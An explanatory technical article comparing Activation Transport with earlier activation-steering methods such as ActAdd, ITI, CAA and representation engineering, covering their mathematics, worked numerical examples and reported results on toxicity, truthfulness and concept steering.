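# Activation Transport compared with steering vectors and representation engineering

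## The five methods and how each one changes a model's activations

Activation steering changes what a neural network produces by editing its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. The best-known methods date from 2023, and most of them add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal state. Activation Transport (AcT), which seven researchers at Apple published in 2024, instead measures how the internal numbers are distributed across many examples and moves them from one distribution to another. The researchers argue that the older methods are special cases of AcT. Whether they are right depends on the details of the older methods, the four most important of which are activation addition (ActAdd), inference-time intervention (ITI), contrastive activation addition (CAA) and representation engineering (RepE).

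### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its final value gives the prediction. An activation is a number that a unit inside the network produces, so a layer's activations also form a vector. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in some early steering work, each token's vector in the stream has 1,600 numbers.

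Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. Each head projects the stream into a smaller space, brings in information from other tokens there, and projects the result back. The feed-forward network then does further processing. Because every layer only adds to the stream, an outside vector added at layer 13 reaches all later layers the same way the model's own contributions do.

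The usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations works is that networks represent many features of their input as directions in activation space, and that the direction for a feature such as love versus hate stays about the same from one input to the next. All the methods that add a fixed vector rely on this assumption.

Steering also takes less computation than fine-tuning, the usual way to change a trained model. Fine-tuning requires backward passes through the network to compute changes to the weights, and memory to store those changes, while finding a steering vector typically requires only forward passes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, timed both on a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Finding a steering vector took under five minutes on one GPU, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten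 minutes on two. Steering therefore used less than a quarter of the GPU time, a useful but modest saving at this model size. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities nobody meant to change, whereas an operator can switch a steering vector off.

### Adding a fixed vector

The simplest recipe is ActAdd, for which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, need just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run each through the model, record the residual stream just before a chosen layer, and subtract one record from the other. When a user's prompt comes in, they add the difference to the stream at the same layer:

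h ← h + c (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations on the two prompts, and c sets the strength. The addition starts at the beginning of the user's prompt and covers only as many positions as the contrast pair has tokens. It affects later tokens through attention. The user has to find a good layer and value of c by trial and error.

Their running example is a vector for weddings. Injecting it at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%, though counting topic words is a lenient test. A later revision of the paper added toxicity experiments, which showed smaller gains. On OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while perplexity (how improbable the text is under another language model, which roughly indicates lost fluency) rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Turner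 and colleagues also include examples of vectors that failed and acknowledge that they tried various contrast pairs before choosing the ones they show.

One pair of prompts is a noisy source. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they are also different words with different associations, and the subtraction keeps all of it. CAA deals with this by averaging. Panickssery and colleagues write multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. One question asks the model whether it consents to being changed so that it uses more slang; answer A is yes and answer B is no. Each question yields two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the very end, and the activations come from that letter's position. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

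v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

The steering vector v is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on the other, so researchers call it a difference of means. At run time, the method adds a multiple of v at a single layer to the activation at every token after the user's prompt.

They built vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 pairs each, and tested them on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The paper's claim that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours on such questions is too strong, because the probability for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, fell from 0.63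 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. In free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, the sycophancy vector worked in the intended direction, while the refusal vector had almost no effect at the same strength. How well a vector steers seems to depend a good deal on the behaviour and how it is measured.

Later papers still use CAA's average to compute a direction, but they differ in where they add it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds its standard direction only at the position just before the answer, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds its direction at every token position. So the name CAA now refers more to how someone found a direction than to where they applied it.

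*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), the earliest of these papers, changes the activations of individual attention heads rather than the stream as a whole. To make models more truthful, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, labeled true or false, from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. For each head in each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token and trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. Many classifiers did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. The team then ranked the heads by classifier accuracy and intervened only on the top ones, 48 in the setting they chose for LLaMA-7B.

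A head can be pushed in one of two directions. The first is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary between true and false. The second runs from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, the same difference of means that CAA uses. In both cases the shift is ασθ, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. The model applies the shift again for each new token.

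The difference-of-means version scored highest. Li and colleagues multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with a push in a random direction, 34.8% with the classifier direction and 42.3% with the difference of means, so they made the last of these their default. The AcT paper mostly benchmarks against the classifier version, which it calls ITI-C, and treats the difference-of-means version as covered by its own mean-shift variant.

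ITI's best-known result is on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, where it raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract describes this score as truthfulness, and truthfulness alone rose by about as much. Alpaca's accuracy on the multiple-choice form of the benchmark rose less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. On plain LLaMA-7B, putting a few worked examples in the prompt did better than ITI (49.5% against 43.5%).

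ITI chooses its heads carefully, but in each layer it only adds a constant vector to the residual stream, because each head's shift is fixed and passes through a fixed matrix before the shifts are summed. Li and colleagues point out that developers can add this vector to the layer's bias term and distribute the edited model, with almost no loss of speed.

### Representation engineering as a wider programme

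RepE is harder to compare with the others because it is a research programme that contains several methods. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) propose studying whole patterns of activation instead of single neurons or circuits, and divide the work into reading and control.

Reading means using the activations to find out whether a concept is present. The basic technique, linear artificial tomography, puts short texts into a template that asks the model how much of a concept each one contains, and records the activations at the last token before the answer. It then pairs up these records, takes the differences, and computes the direction along which the differences vary most (the first principal component), which is called the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough, and labels are used only to choose the sign and the best layer. The dot product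 of the vector with the activations on a new text then measures the concept. A reading vector for honesty correctly identified whether the model was under instructions to be honest or dishonest in over 90% of held-out cases. Such readings can mislead, though. For example, an indicator for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless output.

For control, Zou and colleagues offer three things to apply:

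- The reading vector itself, which pushes every input in the same direction.
- A contrast vector. The model processes the current input under two opposite instructions, such as to answer truthfully and to answer untruthfully, and the difference between the two sets of activations becomes the vector. It therefore changes with the input, and it more than triples the computation needed to run the model.
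- Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which trains small additional weight matrices until the model's activations match a shifted target. This is fine-tuning with a target inside the network, and so not steering in the strict sense.

RepE also describes three ways to apply a vector v to activations R. The first is to add or subtract it, R ± v. A piece-wise version, R + sign(Rᵀv)v, strengthens whichever tendency is already there. Projection, R − (Rᵀv/‖v‖²)v, removes the part of the activations that lies along v. The size of this change depends on the original activations, so projection is not a constant shift. AcT's list of special cases includes RepE only as the contrast vector with plain addition.

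On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 35.9% without intervention. A variant of ActAdd raised the score to 38.8%, the reading vector to 42.4%, LoRRA to 47.5% and the contrast vector to 54.0%. Letting the vector vary with the input improved the score on this benchmark more than finding a better fixed vector did.

Like the ITI results for a different concept, Zou and colleagues' results show that the direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for steering. When they compared ways of finding a direction for utility (how good or bad a situation is), the direction from logistic regression classified best but hardly changed the model's behaviour when they pushed activations along it. The difference of means did best across their tests overall, which partly explains why such a crude average is still used.

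### Activation Transport

AcT (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*) starts from the same kind of data. It runs a source set and a target set of sentences through the model, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, with typically a few hundred in each. For each activation separately, it then fits a map that moves the values on the source set towards those on the target set. It fits these maps at many layers, in order from first to last, because changing an early layer alters what the later ones receive. A strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (full transport) sets how far the activations move. The method also works on image generators, where it can gradually strengthen an artistic style or remove a pink elephant that appears because the user asked for a picture without one.

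The maps come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. This is the speciality of Marco Cuturi, one of AcT's seven authors. His 2013 paper on Sinkhorn distances made approximate transport fast enough for machine learning, and he and Gabriel Peyré wrote the standard book on computing it, *Computational Optimal Transport* (2019). He joined Apple in January 2022 and is also a professor of statistics at ENSAE in Paris, according to LOGML's short biography, *Marco Cuturi*. His recorded position on steering is the one in the papers he co-authored, AcT and its 2025 successor *LinEAS*, which fits the maps for all layers together.

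Rodríguez and colleagues' main criticism of the earlier methods is that a constant shift doesn't account for how the activations are spread. Suppose that an activation is spread evenly from 0 to 10 on toxic sentences and from 6 to 8 on non-toxic ones. The averages are 5 and 7, so a difference of means adds 2 to everything, and a value of 10 becomes 12, which neither kind of sentence ever produces. The next layer then receives an input unlike those in its training, which Rodríguez and colleagues argue can weaken the steering and harm the model's general performance. They show that the spreads on toxic and non-toxic sentences do differ in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. Consistent with their argument, Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small because larger ones spoiled the text. But almost any edit will spoil the text if it is large enough, so this alone does not show that the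 constant shift is to blame.

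## The mathematics: when a steering vector is a transport map

Avoiding this overshoot takes a map that accounts for the spread of the activations as well as their average. For a single activation, optimal transport has an exact answer, which is to match ranks. The lowest source value goes to the lowest target value, the median goes to the median, and so on:

T(a) = Q(F(a))

Here F(a) is the fraction of source values at or below a, and Q maps that fraction to the target value with the same rank. Matching ranks minimizes the total squared distance because it never makes two values cross. If 0 and 1 move to 5 and 6, the squared distances add up to 25 + 25 = 50 when the values stay in order and 36 + 16 = 52 when they swap.

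### From ranks to a straight line

A large model can have millions of activations, and storing F and Q for each one would take too much memory. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore replace the exact map with a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β. They sort the source values and the target values, pair them by rank, and choose the slope ω and intercept β that give the smallest squared error. The result, Linear-AcT, is ordinary least-squares regression on the two sorted lists:

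ω = Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ²,  β = m_b − ωm_a

Here m_a and m_b are the source and target averages, and ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ are the i-th sorted source and target values minus those averages.

Suppose an activation takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the source sentences and 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 on the target sentences. The averages are 2 and 6, so difference-of-means steering adds 4 to every value and produces 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The average now matches the target, but 4 is below the target range and 8 is above it. For Linear-AcT, the numerator of ω is 5 and the denominator is 10, so ω = 0.5 and β = 5. This map sends 0 to 5, 1 to 5.5 and so on, matching all five target values exactly.

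A preprint of the paper by Rodríguez and colleagues gives a different formula for ω, with the target's sum of squares, Σ b̃ᵢ², in the denominator. In the example, this gives ω = 2 and maps the source values to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which is worse than the plain shift. The preprint's formula is a misprint, because least squares requires the source's sum of squares, which the conference version uses.

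When both distributions are Gaussian, the exact map is itself a straight line, with a slope equal to the ratio of the standard deviations:

T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a)

Rodríguez and colleagues warn against confusing this formula with Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT's slope is this formula's slope multiplied by r, the correlation between the sorted lists, so ω = r·σ_b/σ_a. In the example, r is 1 because both lists are evenly spaced. If the target values were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 instead, r would be about 0.71, and the fitted line would send the source to −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, because no straight line can reproduce a target with such a different shape. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that the simplification is reasonable because most activations have a single-peaked distribution, and they leave distributions with several peaks to later work.

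If the two spreads are equal, the Gaussian slope is 1 and the map becomes a + (m_b − m_a). This map is Mean-AcT, which shifts activations by the same difference of means that CAA adds.

### Using the maps inside a network

Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer. They fit the first layer's maps, run the sentences through the model again with those maps applied, use the resulting activations to fit the second layer's maps, and so on. In an early version of the LinEAS paper, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (2025), Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly removes the inconsistencies between layers, because the fit at each layer still ignores its effect on later ones. LinEAS uses the same straight-line maps but trains them all together, minimising the squared gaps between sorted activations, summed over every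 layer.

The fitted line is least reliable at extreme values, where there are few sentences to fit it on. To remove a behaviour, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore move only activations within the range they observed on the source sentences, though they move every activation to induce a concept. The restriction matters most when the source is narrower than the target. Reversing the example gives a source of 5 to 7, a target of 0 to 4 and the line T(a) = 2a − 10. The line would send an activation of 3, which is already in the target range, to −4, but the restriction leaves it at 3.

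With this rule, however, the map no longer keeps activations in order. In the original direction, an activation of 4 moves to 7 while one of 4.1 stays where it is, so strictly speaking the map is no longer an optimal transport map. It is also no longer a straight line, so developers can't merge it into the model's weights as they can with a straight line at a fixed strength.

Rodríguez and colleagues introduce a further approximation by averaging each activation over the tokens in a sentence before they fit anything. They found that averaging reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, less than using the last token did. During generation, however, the line acts on each token separately. Single tokens usually vary more than sentence averages do, so a perfect match between the averages does not guarantee a match between the tokens.

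### What "special case" can mean

Rodríguez and colleagues write that "most existing methods are equivalent to a mean transport map". They support this with a table that puts eight earlier methods into the form ωa + β, usually with a strength λ multiplying β. The methods that matter here look like this:

| Method | Slope ω | Shift β | When the source values land on the target values |
|---|---|---|---|
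| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts | The distributions differ by exactly that shift |
| CAA | 1 | m_b − m_a | The distributions differ only in their averages |
| ITI, difference of means | 1 | m_b − m_a | As for CAA, and the strength is right in every head |
| ITI, classifier | 1 | Classifier direction | The distributions differ by exactly that shift |
| RepE, contrast vector | 1 | Changes with each input | No general condition |
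| Mean-AcT | 1 | m_b − m_a | The distributions differ only in their averages |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted | m_b − ωm_a | The distributions have the same shape, apart from position and scale |

If "special case" means that a method fits the formula, every fixed steering vector is a special case, since adding a vector is the same as setting ω to 1 and β to that vector. This is a weak claim, because the random push that Li and colleagues used as a control for ITI also fits the formula, and nobody would call that transport towards truthfulness. Even this weak claim is strained for RepE's contrast vector, because the shift changes with the input. If β could change with the input too, any intervention would fit the formula with ω set to 1.

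Adding a steering vector is also an optimal transport map, but this is not very informative, because adding any vector is one, even a vector in a random direction. For squared distance, a map is optimal between a distribution and its image under that map whenever the map is the gradient of a convex function. Adding a vector v to an activation a is the gradient of ½‖a‖² + v·a, which is convex for every v. RepE's piece-wise operator, which adds or subtracts v depending on the sign of v·a, is optimal too, because it is the gradient of the convex function ½‖a‖² + |v·a|, even though it does not have the form ωa + β.

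Adding a steering vector maps the source distribution onto the target distribution only if the target is an exact copy of the source, shifted by that vector. The vector must then equal the difference between the two means. ActAdd takes its vector from a single pair of prompts, so it will rarely equal this difference. ITI's classifier direction can differ from it even with unlimited data. If the source and target are Gaussian with means m_a and m_b and the same covariance matrix Σ, the correct shift is m_b − m_a, but the best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹(m_b − m_a), which gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have variances 4 and 1, and their means differ by 2 and 1, the correct shift is (2, 1) and the classifier's direction is (0.5, 1).

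Of the eight earlier methods in the table, only CAA and one version of ITI use the difference of means as their shift, so "most" is an overstatement. Even that version of ITI generally won't shift every head by the full difference of means at a single strength setting, because ITI sets the length of each head's shift from the spread of that head's activations.

Even for CAA, the shift reaches the target only when the source and target activations have equal spreads, and Rodríguez and colleagues' measurements on Gemma2-2B show that they usually don't. Their case against constant shifts depends on this mismatch. Their unification can therefore rest only on the formula the methods share, which is useful for comparing them but gives no reason to think that the older ones move activations to the right place.

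Of the RepE methods that the table leaves out, the reading vector would fit the formula. LoRRA would not, because it has no fixed map on activations. Projection is linear, but it would not fit either, because it mixes activations, while the formula applies a separate slope and shift to each one. For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from a pair of activations replaces each with half its difference from the other.

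Rodríguez and colleagues draw another contrast over the strength λ. AcT interpolates between the original activation and the transported one, while the older methods multiply their vector by λ. For a pure shift the two are identical:

(1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) = a + λβ

Mean-AcT and CAA therefore differ here only in convention. If β is the difference of means, λ = 1 makes the averages equal in both methods, and a CAA user can also keep λ between 0 and 1. Mean-AcT differs more substantially from ActAdd and ITI's classifier version, whose vectors have no natural full length.

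For Linear-AcT, interpolation changes the slope of the map to 1 + λ(ω − 1). In the worked example, λ = 0.5 gives 0.75a + 2.5, which moves the activations halfway to their targets. At λ = 2 the slope is zero and every activation becomes 10. Above 2 the slope is negative, so the order of the activations reverses. Linear-AcT users therefore have more reason than CAA users to keep λ below 1, because a larger λ in CAA moves the activations further but preserves their spacing.

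### An earlier derivation

The link between steering vectors and optimal transport predates AcT. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that makes the average of the source activations equal to the target's while changing them least, in squared distance. That map adds the difference of means to each source activation, and it is the only solution as long as the source activations vary in every direction.

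Of all the maps that make the averages equal, including curved ones, a constant shift by m_b − m_a moves the activations the smallest average squared distance. Every such map must move the activations by m_b − m_a on average, and any variation around that average adds to the squared distance.

This justifies CAA's vector better than the argument in AcT does, because it does not require equal spreads and it identifies what the shift achieves. Singh and colleagues build on a result by Nora Belrose and co-authors that no linear classifier can separate two sets of activations better than chance exactly when their averages are equal. Shifting one set by the difference of means is the smallest change that makes the averages equal. A non-linear classifier may still tell the sets apart, so the shift falls well short of matching their distributions.

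Singh and colleagues then require the covariances to match too. Writing Σ_a and Σ_b for the source and target covariance matrices, the cheapest affine map is

T(a) = m_b + W(a − m_a),  W = Σ_a^(−½) (Σ_a^(½) Σ_b Σ_a^(½))^(½) Σ_a^(−½)

They point out that this is the optimal transport map between two Gaussians. For a single activation, W reduces to σ_b/σ_a, the slope in the Gaussian formula above. In their tests, this map reduced gender bias in an occupation classifier and toxicity in generated text more than the plain shift did, though the steered text was somewhat less fluent.

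The conference version of AcT does not cite this work, although it came out earlier in 2024 and contains both the case for the mean shift and the Gaussian transport map. AcT adds the rank-based fit, sequential estimation across layers, the range rule and the extension to image generators.

The main mathematical difference is that W is a full matrix, while Linear-AcT transforms each activation separately and so ignores correlations between them. For example, two activations might both have average 0 and variance 1 in the source and in the target, but be uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. Each activation on its own already has the right distribution, so Linear-AcT leaves both unchanged. The full-matrix map replaces the pair (a₁, a₂) with roughly (0.89a₁ + 0.45a₂, 0.45a₁ + 0.89a₂), which has the right correlation.

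Linear-AcT maps each activation separately because a joint map over all activations would need a prohibitive amount of data and slow down generation, according to Apple's summary of the work by Rodríguez and colleagues. On Gemma2-2B, it stores two numbers for each of 2,304 activations at 52 places in the network, or 0.91 megabytes in total. Full matrices at the same places would take about 1.1 gigabytes. A few hundred sentences are also too few to determine a 2,304-by-2,304 covariance matrix, and Singh and colleagues' formula assumes that this matrix has full rank. Singh and colleagues compressed Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions for their bias experiments.

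Singh and colleagues also steer more selectively, applying the map only to activations that seem to belong to the source. They judge this with a small classifier or by checking whether the activation is closer to the source average or the target average. AcT's only comparable safeguard is the range rule. Where the source and target ranges overlap, AcT also moves activations that come from harmless text. A mean shift would move the average of such text from m_b to m_b + (m_b − m_a), overshooting the target average by the distance between the two averages.

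### Steering by density ratio

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) derives the older steering vectors in a different way, by modeling steering as a Schrödinger bridge. The bridge is the random process closest to pure diffusion among all those that start at the undesired distribution and end at the desired one. Activation vectors within a layer vary little in length, so the paper's method, COBRAS, works on a sphere and changes only each vector's direction.

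Estimating the bridge starts by giving every pair of an undesired and a desired activation a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2ε), where d is the distance between the two on the sphere and ε controls how much distance matters. The Sinkhorn algorithm then adjusts the weights until every sample has its correct share. The steering direction at each activation is a weighted pull towards desired samples minus a weighted pull towards undesired ones, so it varies between activations.

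As ε grows, the weights on all pairs become equal, regardless of distance. Dalili and colleagues prove that, for fixed samples and fixed smoothing, the steering direction then approaches the gradient of log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are smoothed estimates of how common an activation is among desired and undesired examples, respectively. This gradient is the direction in which an activation most quickly becomes more typical of the desired examples relative to the undesired ones.

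They also interpret older methods as cases of this density-ratio rule. If both distributions are Gaussian with identity covariance, the gradient of the log density ratio is m_b − m_a everywhere, which is CAA's direction. A logistic classifier estimates the log ratio, and the gradient of that estimate is ITI's classifier direction. These matches cover only the direction of the push, not its size.

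ITI's classifier direction thus fits naturally into this account but not into AcT's. But the density-ratio rule appears in the limit where transport costs vanish and the pairing of source with target carries no information, so it is not a form of transport onto the target. With a shared covariance Σ other than the identity, the gradient becomes Σ⁻¹(m_b − m_a), and CAA's vector generally no longer points along it. Li and colleagues found that the difference of means steered better than the classifier direction, which is some evidence for the transport account, though from one model and one benchmark.

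The two rules differ even for a single activation. If the worked example's distributions are Gaussian, with averages of 2 and 6 and variances of 2 and 0.5, the density-ratio gradient is 11 − 1.5a. This gradient is positive below about 7.3 and negative above, so activations that follow it long enough converge to about 7.3, which is higher than any target value in the sample. Linear-AcT maps the same activations to values spread evenly from 5 to 7.

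## Controlled comparisons of effect, robustness and fluency

Rescaling is what separates AcT from a steering vector, so the most informative experiments run Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT side by side. The two are closer than they look. Linear-AcT moves an activation a by

T(a) − a = (m_b − m_a) + (ω − 1)(a − m_a)

and the second term averages to zero over the source sentences. At full strength both methods therefore push the source activations equally far on average. Linear-AcT pushes some values further than others, and any advantage over Mean-AcT has to come from that.

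### Toxicity

Rodríguez and colleagues prompted Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B with 1,000 text openings that tend to draw out toxic language, and repeated the test five times. They measured how many of the continuations were toxic, using a classifier and, separately, a language-model judge. To measure damage, they recorded the steered model's MMLU accuracy, its perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and the perplexity of its continuations under Mistral-7B. For each method, they report results for the best type of layer, at the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1.

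| Model and method | Strength | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, continuations | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | – | 4.17 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| ActAdd | 0.5 | 3.96 | 13.43 | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| ITI, classifier | 8 | 0.74 | 5.36 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 0.54 | 4.10 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
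| Linear-AcT | 1 | 0.56 | 4.14 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | – | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.3 | 5.57 | 15.73 | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| ITI, classifier | 3 | 1.60 | 6.53 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 1.38 | 5.60 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 1.35 | 6.68 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

On Gemma, toxicity measured by the classifier fell 7.5-fold with Linear-AcT, 7.7-fold with Mean-AcT and 5.6-fold with ITI, while MMLU fell by 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. The ratios exaggerate the differences between the methods because so little toxicity remains. Both versions of AcT leave five or six toxic continuations per 1,000 and ITI leaves seven, with standard deviations of two to four between runs. On Llama, ITI did slightly better than Linear-AcT by the judge's scores. ActAdd, which uses a single pair of prompts, barely reduced toxicity on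 either model.

Rodríguez and colleagues do not explain why rescaling added so little. The spreads on Gemma are unequal, so equal spreads cannot be the reason. A more likely reason is that the average push, which both methods share, already removes nearly all the toxicity that the classifier can detect. The rescaling may also be badly calibrated, because it is calculated from the spread of sentence averages but applied to single tokens.

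On Gemma, the rescaling in Linear-AcT also harmed the model more than Mean-AcT's constant shift did. Linear-AcT raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.81, compared with 0.23 for Mean-AcT, and its continuations were less fluent. If constant shifts harm a model by pushing its activations out of their usual range, one would expect Mean-AcT to do worse. Linear-AcT did produce more diverse continuations than the other two steering methods. Its score for how much the continuations resemble one another, where lower means more diverse, was 0.134, compared with 0.140 for Mean-AcT, 0.144 for ITI and 0.130 for the unsteered model.

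The two perplexities also rank the methods differently. On Gemma, ITI raised perplexity the most of the three methods on Wikipedia (by 0.92) and the least on the steered model's own continuations (by 0.76). Perplexity on fixed text shows whether the steered model can still predict ordinary prose. Perplexity on continuations is closer to what a reader would notice, but repetitive text scores well on it because loops are easy to predict. The rule for choosing steering strengths limited only the perplexity on Wikipedia.

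### Concepts, truthfulness and images

Rescaling made more difference when the aim was to add a concept. For each of seven concepts, including football, clouds and flowers, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps on Gemma2-2B from 700 sentences about other things to 700 containing the concept. They generated 500 sentences at each strength. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, where a median of 87% of sentences contained it and perplexity was 8.5. Above 1, the concept became rarer and perplexity rose quickly. With Mean-AcT, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 2.5.

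With a strength of about 5, ITI matched Linear-AcT's result at about the same perplexity, so Linear-AcT's only advantage here was that its best strength was predictable. Needing a strength of 5 instead of 1 is not a problem in itself, but ITI's best strength varied between tasks. On Gemma, it was 8 for toxicity and 2 for truthfulness. It also varied between concepts. At 10, ITI still produced readable sentences about football, but its text about clouds broke down into fragments of cloud names.

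Rodríguez and colleagues measured truthfulness with the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 21.05% to 26.00% on Gemma and from 25.46% to 33.22% on Llama, gains of 4.95 and 7.76 percentage points. Mean-AcT gained 4.02 and 7.42 points, and ITI gained 3.48 and 4.65. In Apple's web post about the work, they describe Linear-AcT's gains as "a 4.9x and 7.5x increase", which mistakes percentage points for multiples. According to the accuracies in the same post, Linear-AcT multiplied accuracy by 1.24 on Gemma and 1.30 on Llama.

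This is better evidence for AcT over ITI than the toxicity test, because the researchers chose ITI's strength so that it reduced MMLU accuracy about as much as AcT did. However, they tested only ITI's classifier version, which is the weaker one on this benchmark. Mean-AcT, the closest substitute for the stronger version, scored within a point of Linear-AcT on both models.

On the image generator SDXL, Linear-AcT at full strength raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to 95% while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the original prompt. ITI could also control style but needed a different strength on each generator. Linear-AcT removed unwanted objects with less damage to the rest of the picture than ITI did, though on FLUX it sometimes failed to remove a white bear or a gorilla.

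### Whether the default setting carries over

Rodríguez and colleagues claim that AcT is robust to the choice of strength, layer and model. Their appendices best support the claim about strength. Full transport was the best setting in almost every toxicity and truthfulness test, whereas ITI needed a strength search each time, and the wrong strength could cut MMLU accuracy by more than half.

The evidence on layer choice varies by task. For toxicity on Gemma, Linear-AcT left between 0.56% and 1.30% of continuations toxic at all three types of layer tested. ITI left 0.74% toxic at the attention layers, slightly better than AcT there. It left 3.08% toxic after the normalization layers and 4.50% at the feed-forward (MLP) layers, where it did not reduce toxicity.

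For truthfulness the pattern reverses:

| Where the method acts in Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT, gain in accuracy | ITI, gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All normalization layers | 4.95 | 2.89 |
| Post-normalization layers only | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| MLP layers | 0.88 | 3.48 |
| Attention layers | 0.66 | 2.13 |

Linear-AcT gains almost nothing outside the first setting, while ITI gains at least two points in all four. This is partly because full transport was a mild intervention in the other three settings, where it lowered MMLU by at most 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for ITI. But getting the headline result still requires searching for the right layers, and the best layers for truthfulness differed from the best layers for toxicity.

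Llama's MLP layers were the worst case for AcT. In the toxicity test, MMLU fell by 3.4 points with Linear-AcT and 4.6 with Mean-AcT, even though the best strengths were below 1. Both runs stayed within the limit on Wikipedia perplexity, so meeting that limit does not rule out a substantial loss of knowledge. In the truthfulness test at full strength, MMLU fell by an average of 4.4 points with Linear-AcT, with large differences between runs, but by only 0.3 with Mean-AcT, so Linear-AcT's rescaling seems to have caused the loss.

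### Fitting all the layers together

The same group presented LinEAS, the jointly trained version of AcT, at NeurIPS in 2025. In the early version of that paper, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted each method on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These are the results for Gemma2-2B, where the harder set consists of 2,546 prompts written to provoke toxicity:

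| Method | Toxic, standard prompts (%) | Toxic, harder prompts (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.00 | 13.39 | 14.79 | 53.0 |
| CAA, middle layer | 4.93 | 14.04 | 14.88 | 51.5 |
| CAA, every layer | 0.80 | 2.44 | 23.52 | 26.9 |
| ITI, classifier | 1.17 | 7.15 | 14.00 | 52.8 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60 | 7.76 | 14.78 | 52.4 |
| LinEAS | 0.73 | 4.02 | 15.46 | 52.2 |

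In this comparison, ITI beats Linear-AcT on Gemma, and its lead grows with more data. With 1,024 sentences per side, 0.30% of continuations were toxic under ITI and 1.07% under Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT reduced toxicity more than ITI on the other three models at both sample sizes, but ITI kept slightly more MMLU accuracy there. Neither method is consistently better, and the 7.5-fold against 5.6-fold result on Gemma depends on the set-up.

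Applying CAA at every layer reached low toxicity by severely damaging the model. Its MMLU score on Gemma was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its perplexity exceeded 1,000 on DeepSeek-7B. Incoherent text is rarely toxic, so a toxicity score means little without a measure of damage to the model. Applying CAA at the middle layer barely changed toxicity on any of the four models.

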